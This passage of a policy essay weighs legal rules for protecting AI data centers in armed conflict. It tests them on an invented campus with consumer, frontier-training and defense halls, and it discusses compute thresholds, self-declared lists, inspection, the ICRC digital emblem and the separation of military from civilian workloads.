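Inspectors can use a count of chips, like a count of centrifuges, to work out the most a site could produce in a given time, but not what it has produced. If they also inspected the cables and switches, they could calculate the site's breakout time, which is how long it would need to complete a forbidden training run, without knowing the owner's intentions. They would not need to classify every workload at a site that could not complete such a run within a year.

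The count would have to include hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through large data centers and sales records. In a hypothetical stock of 10 million accelerators, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 150,000. If one owner could collect and connect them, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in 19 days, but this would be difficult to do secretly. According to the comment on Plan A, a covert project would probably have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement, even if its organizers were very competent.

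## Possible coverage rules, tested on a mixed campus

Suppose a company owns a campus with three halls, 300 meters apart, which share a substation and a cooling plant. The consumer hall has 60,000 accelerators, which run a public chatbot and a service that hospitals use to read scans. The training hall has 100,000 accelerators, linked for a single frontier training run. The defense hall has 5,000, which run models for the host country's defense ministry. A drone that hit one hall would probably burn only that hall, but a hit on the substation would stop all three.

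The table applies five possible rules to this invented campus.

| Rule | Consumer hall | Training hall | Defense hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack would endanger civilians | Covered if the hospitals have no backup | Covered only if an attack could also stop the hospital service | Covered only if an attack could also stop the hospital service |
| Site is on a self-declared list | Covered | Covered | Covered |
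| Inspectors confirm civilian inference | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| No current military use | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hall needs over a year to perform 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Only the inspection rule protects commercial inference and leaves out frontier training, and it needs the most cooperation from the owner.

### Danger and lists

A data center has no radioactive inventory, so the danger to people outside comes mainly from losing services they depend on, in this case the hospital service. A rule modeled on Article 56 would forbid an attack that might cause severe civilian losses by stopping that service, even if the consumer hall had become a military objective. Article 56 also restricts attacks on military objectives near a nuclear power station. A similar clause would protect the training and defense halls if burning them could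 cut the hospital service's power.

The owner could exploit this by keeping the shared substation and selling the hospital service without a backup. A more responsible owner who ran a second copy abroad would lose protection, because an attack would no longer put patients at risk. An attacker would say that the hospitals had a backup, or that their doctors could read the scans themselves, and outsiders would struggle to check either claim during a war.

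A self-declared list needs no evidence about harm. If the host government listed the campus by its coordinates, as India and Pakistan do with their nuclear sites, the rule would cover all three halls. The company could then enlarge the training hall or rent more space to the ministry without losing protection. An attacker could claim that a hall built after the last exchange of lists was not covered, or that the government had listed an army headquarters because it had a server room. A clear definition and prompt updates would answer most such claims.

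The list would also need the right parties. India and Pakistan each list installations on their own soil, but Amazon's buildings in Bahrain belong to an American company. An agreement would have covered those buildings only if Iran had made it with Bahrain, or with the United States on terms that included sites abroad.

### Function and military use

Under the inspection rule, instruments could often detect ordinary training in the consumer hall, but a power meter cannot show whether a request comes from a student or an artillery officer, so inspectors would also need to check the customers. The owner could have the consumer hall generate practice attempts for a model in the training hall, or let the ministry buy access through an ordinary commercial account. An attacker could cite an unexplained alarm or a monitoring gap to claim that the hall had lost its protection.

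A rule protecting facilities with no current military use would cover the frontier run, as long as the ministry had no part in it. It would protect the training hall better than existing law does, because the ministry's plans to use the next model would no longer count. The company could then train a general model under protection and deliver it to the army afterwards.

Company policies against military use are weak evidence that military customers will stay away. Buzatu notes in *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written for the ICT4Peace foundation, that OpenAI deleted its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Google removed its commitments against weapons and some kinds of surveillance a year later.

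An attacker would only need to allege a military customer. When Ukraine hit Russian warehouses in 2026, President Zelensky said they supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. Just Security explains that this claim complicated the legal assessment, because the warehouses would be lawful targets if it was true. A claim about software in a data center would be even harder to check.

### A computing threshold

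A compute threshold can be applied without asking who a hall's customers are or what it is currently running. Suppose a rule covers any hall that would need more than a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. At the chip speed and 40 percent utilization assumed for the earlier breakout times, it would cover halls with fewer than about 7,900 accelerators. The training hall would need 29 days, the consumer hall 48 days and the defense hall about 19 months, so the rule would protect only the defense hall, which works for the military.

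Slow links between small groups of chips would let the consumer hall qualify, because it could no longer do one large training run. A separate exclusion for military work would remove the defense hall, but someone would then have to check the customers after all.

The owner could also divide the training hall into 13 buildings of about 7,700 accelerators each. Each building would qualify for coverage on its own, but with fast enough connections they could still finish the run together in 29 days. To prevent this, the rule could count connected halls together. But if the owner then linked all three halls, the campus would have 165,000 accelerators and could finish the run in less than 18 days, so the rule would cover none of it. An attacker could still claim that a hall below the limit had hidden cables or faster chips than its owner had declared.

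### Special status and the digital emblem

Proposals for special legal status are still at an early stage. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, holds that data centers should not count as lawful targets. It also asks governments and operators to take precautions to keep data centers from becoming lawful targets, thereby conceding that military use can change their status. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) calls for an international legal framework to protect data centers and seabed cables.

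Several earlier proposals deal with hacking instead of bombs. Under UN norms from 2015, as Lawfare summarizes them, states should not conduct cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a 2023 proposal from the German Council on Foreign Relations that pairs of states declare they will not conduct cyber operations against selected critical infrastructure. If states extended such declarations to physical attacks and named data centers in them, they would have something close to the list rule.

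The ICRC's digital emblem project is further along, but its purpose is narrower. The ICRC wants a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross, so that an attacker in a computer network can recognize the systems of hospitals and humanitarian organizations, which the law already protects. The ICRC (2026) stresses that the emblem is not a cybersecurity tool and, like a painted red cross, cannot block an attack.

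States and the Red Cross movement encouraged work on a digital emblem in a resolution adopted by consensus, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Engineers are discussing technical standards for it at the Internet Engineering Task Force. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* lists a related technical report, still under study, for January 2028.

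On the invented campus, the emblem might mark the hospitals' systems in the consumer hall, but not the chatbot beside them. It would not stop a drone, and its scope is unclear even for cyber operations. heise online's *DIEM* reports that a participant in the standards talks asked whether an emblem on a connection would protect the domain, the data or the computer. Red Cross representatives also recommended that other working groups handle users who have no protection under international law. Commercial inference would therefore need a new legal status before an emblem could cover it.

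### Moving the ministry out

Separating military work from civilian services has more support in existing law. Parties to a conflict must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attacks, and Just Security suggests three ways to do this for data centers. Armed forces could stay out of centers that serve civilians, keep sensitive work in physically separate units, or at least avoid sharing centers with critical services such as health and banking.

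South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and Just Security reports that North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. Amazon also makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon. Either model would move the defense ministry off the campus. Under the last of the three precautions, the ministry could instead move into the frontier training hall, away from the hospital service. That would reduce the risk to patients, but it would also make the hall a military objective.

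The duty depends on what is feasible, and governments have not settled how far it goes. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation. International lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that a military's decision to share commercial infrastructure with civilians could itself raise legal concerns if it made a strike more likely. Buzatu wants states to separate military and civilian uses as far as feasible, with systems that auditors can check. She also proposes talks among governments, companies and civil society on how the law applies to military AI in private clouds. Her model for these talks is the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military companies.

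### Critical infrastructure

Some governments have already designated data centers as critical infrastructure. In the World Economic Forum article *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour cites the United Kingdom's 2024 decision and the European Union's NIS2 rules, which impose cybersecurity and resilience duties on cloud and data center providers. He wants more governments to designate AI computing as critical infrastructure and to let companies move data abroad temporarily in an emergency.

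These measures would help the campus recover from an attack, but they would not make attacking it illegal. India already classifies data centers with sensitive workloads as critical infrastructure. Jain (2026) observes in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* that such a label cannot stop a drone. An enemy could also quote a government that calls a building strategic to justify attacking it, though the label is not a legal ground for attack.

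### Does dual use defeat any line?

A rule covering commercial inference would have to separate training from inference and civilian customers from military ones, and no single measurement can establish both distinctions. Accelerators can switch quickly between training and inference, and one model can answer a student and an intelligence officer in the same minute. Buzatu adds that cloud systems spread work across many buildings and are designed to be opaque to outsiders. An owner could also qualify for protection honestly in peacetime and then change the work when war began, when that protection would matter most.

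However, states already protect some dual-use objects. A power reactor can supply electricity to a city and an army's radar and make plutonium for bombs, and Article 56 may still protect it. The reply is that radiation gives attackers the same reason for restraint whatever the reactor is used for, while a data center contains no comparable hazard. This reply is persuasive against rules that depend on function or danger, but less so against a list, because a list does not require a site to stay civilian.

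Supporters of separation and inspection would change the building so that inspectors have less to judge. The company would move the ministry elsewhere and divide the consumer hall's 60,000 accelerators into about 830 groups of 72, with only slow links between them. Inspectors could then rule out a frontier run by counting the chips and checking the cables, though they might miss some small training jobs.

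The attacks on Osirak and on Iran's inspected plants are the obvious evidence against this position. Its defenders can answer that safeguards never came with a promise not to attack, and that Iran's 60 percent uranium was close to weapons grade, while the rebuilt consumer hall would be many years from producing a frontier model. That longer delay should make restraint less risky for a rival, but not if the rival feared the hall's use for inference, either for military purposes or for automated AI research.

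### Judging no site, or adding no rule

Protecting every facility on a list would avoid these arguments, because nobody would need to classify the halls, admit inspectors or prove what a model was for. The list might also be short. The Modern War Institute considers a future in which much economic activity depends on "a few dozen" very large campuses. If two rivals each had such campuses within the other's reach, both would have something to lose by breaking the agreement.

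The objection to the list is that an army would have to spare the computers its enemy uses to choose targets. A government that relied on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to stop a frontier run would also have to give up physical attacks on the training hall. Defenders of the list could reply that states might cap the number of entries, so a state that listed a military site would have to leave off a commercial one. Governments could deal with frontier training separately, through inspections and sanctions. The cap is useful, but it would do little on a mixed campus, because one entry covers all three halls.

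Others would add no norm because they think existing law already treats the three halls sensibly. It protects the consumer hall if it is civilian, requires evidence of a military purpose before anyone bombs the training hall, and allows proportionate attacks on the defense hall. A special rule for some data centers might imply that the rest deserve less care. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, treats faithful implementation of existing law as central to protecting civilians as warfare becomes more digital.

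But after more than a decade of talks, governments still disagree about what counts as an "attack" in cyberspace under existing law and whether data is an "object" (UNIDIR, 2026). The importance of backups is also disputed. Unlike Just Security, UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* says the attacker should assess the military advantage without considering backups.

Supporters of existing law can answer that a new treaty would need agreement from the same governments, and that Iran, Russia and Ukraine have not published evidence of military use at each building they struck. Better compliance with existing law would have helped in those cases, but the owner of the consumer hall still would not know in advance whether an enemy would accept that the hall was civilian.

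### Separate or shelter

Protection encourages separation only if mixing the halls puts the owner at a disadvantage. Suppose a rule covered any hall with civilian customers. The company could protect its frontier model by giving 1 percent of the training hall's accelerators to the chatbot, which would lengthen the 29-day run by only about seven hours. If civilians had to use half the hall, the run would take 58 days, and if they had to use 90 percent, it would take about nine and a half months. Requiring a high civilian share is therefore much better than requiring only some civilian use, provided that inspectors can measure the share.

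The ministry has its own reasons to stay, since under the ICRC's view of mixed buildings, military work gains some protection by sharing a hall with civilian servers. The American and Israeli view removes much of that protection but leaves the civilian customers more exposed.

Dispersal has military advantages too. War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* argues that governments should spread their data and computing across several places, including commercial clouds, partly to "complicate targeting". The author works for Microsoft and declares a commercial interest. Dispersal may well make a state harder to defeat, but it also leaves an enemy less able to tell which commercial buildings to spare.

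A hall-by-hall rule could reward separation if the consumer hall gained protection only after the ministry had left it. The Lieber Institute, at the US Military Academy, supports a similar approach under existing law, in which a data center's buildings, servers and data are assessed separately. An attacker could still target the substation because it powers the defense hall, and stop the hospital service as well. Real separation would require separate power and cooling, and enough distance between halls that a weapon that missed one would not hit another.

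The company might accept losing the ministry as a customer if that made the other halls safer, since the defense hall has only 3 percent of the campus's accelerators. But the government that would draw up the list would also have to move its own software, and it may prefer not to.

### What disclosure gives an attacker

Publishing a large campus's location reveals little. UNIDIR describes data centers as often the size of small cities and hard to hide, and an Iranian outlet compiled its list of 29 technology targets without any such agreement. Details of what each hall does are much more sensitive. If inspectors certified that the consumer hall was civilian, an enemy could look for the military servers in the other two. A public map of the cables, cooling and power supply would help it choose where to strike.

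SecurityWeek reports similar concerns about the ICRC's project, namely that digital emblems could identify "soft targets" for malicious actors and that others could use them to claim protection falsely. Governments could exchange data center locations publicly and give hall plans only to inspectors. An attacker that wanted to comply would then know which campus to avoid, but not which hall. If the rule left frontier training unprotected, the attacker would need the hall plan to spare the consumer hall, and that plan would also show it where the training hall is.

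Some proposals accept this exposure on purpose. A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would gather AI chips into monitored sites. According to its commentary, this would also make the chips easier to destroy if a party persistently violated the treaty. Owners would have less reason to declare every chip if doing so made a later attack easier and gave them no assurance in return.

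TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* describes recommendations from October 2026 in which the Russian government sorts data centers into strategic, economic and corporate sites and suggests camouflage, signal jamming and underground construction. These measures could add roughly 5 to 10 percent to a facility's cost. That is cheap compared with losing the building, and the protection does not depend on an enemy keeping a promise. But camouflage makes a data center harder for a careful attacker to recognize and spare, and underground construction makes it harder to find by satellite if its owner starts a forbidden training run.
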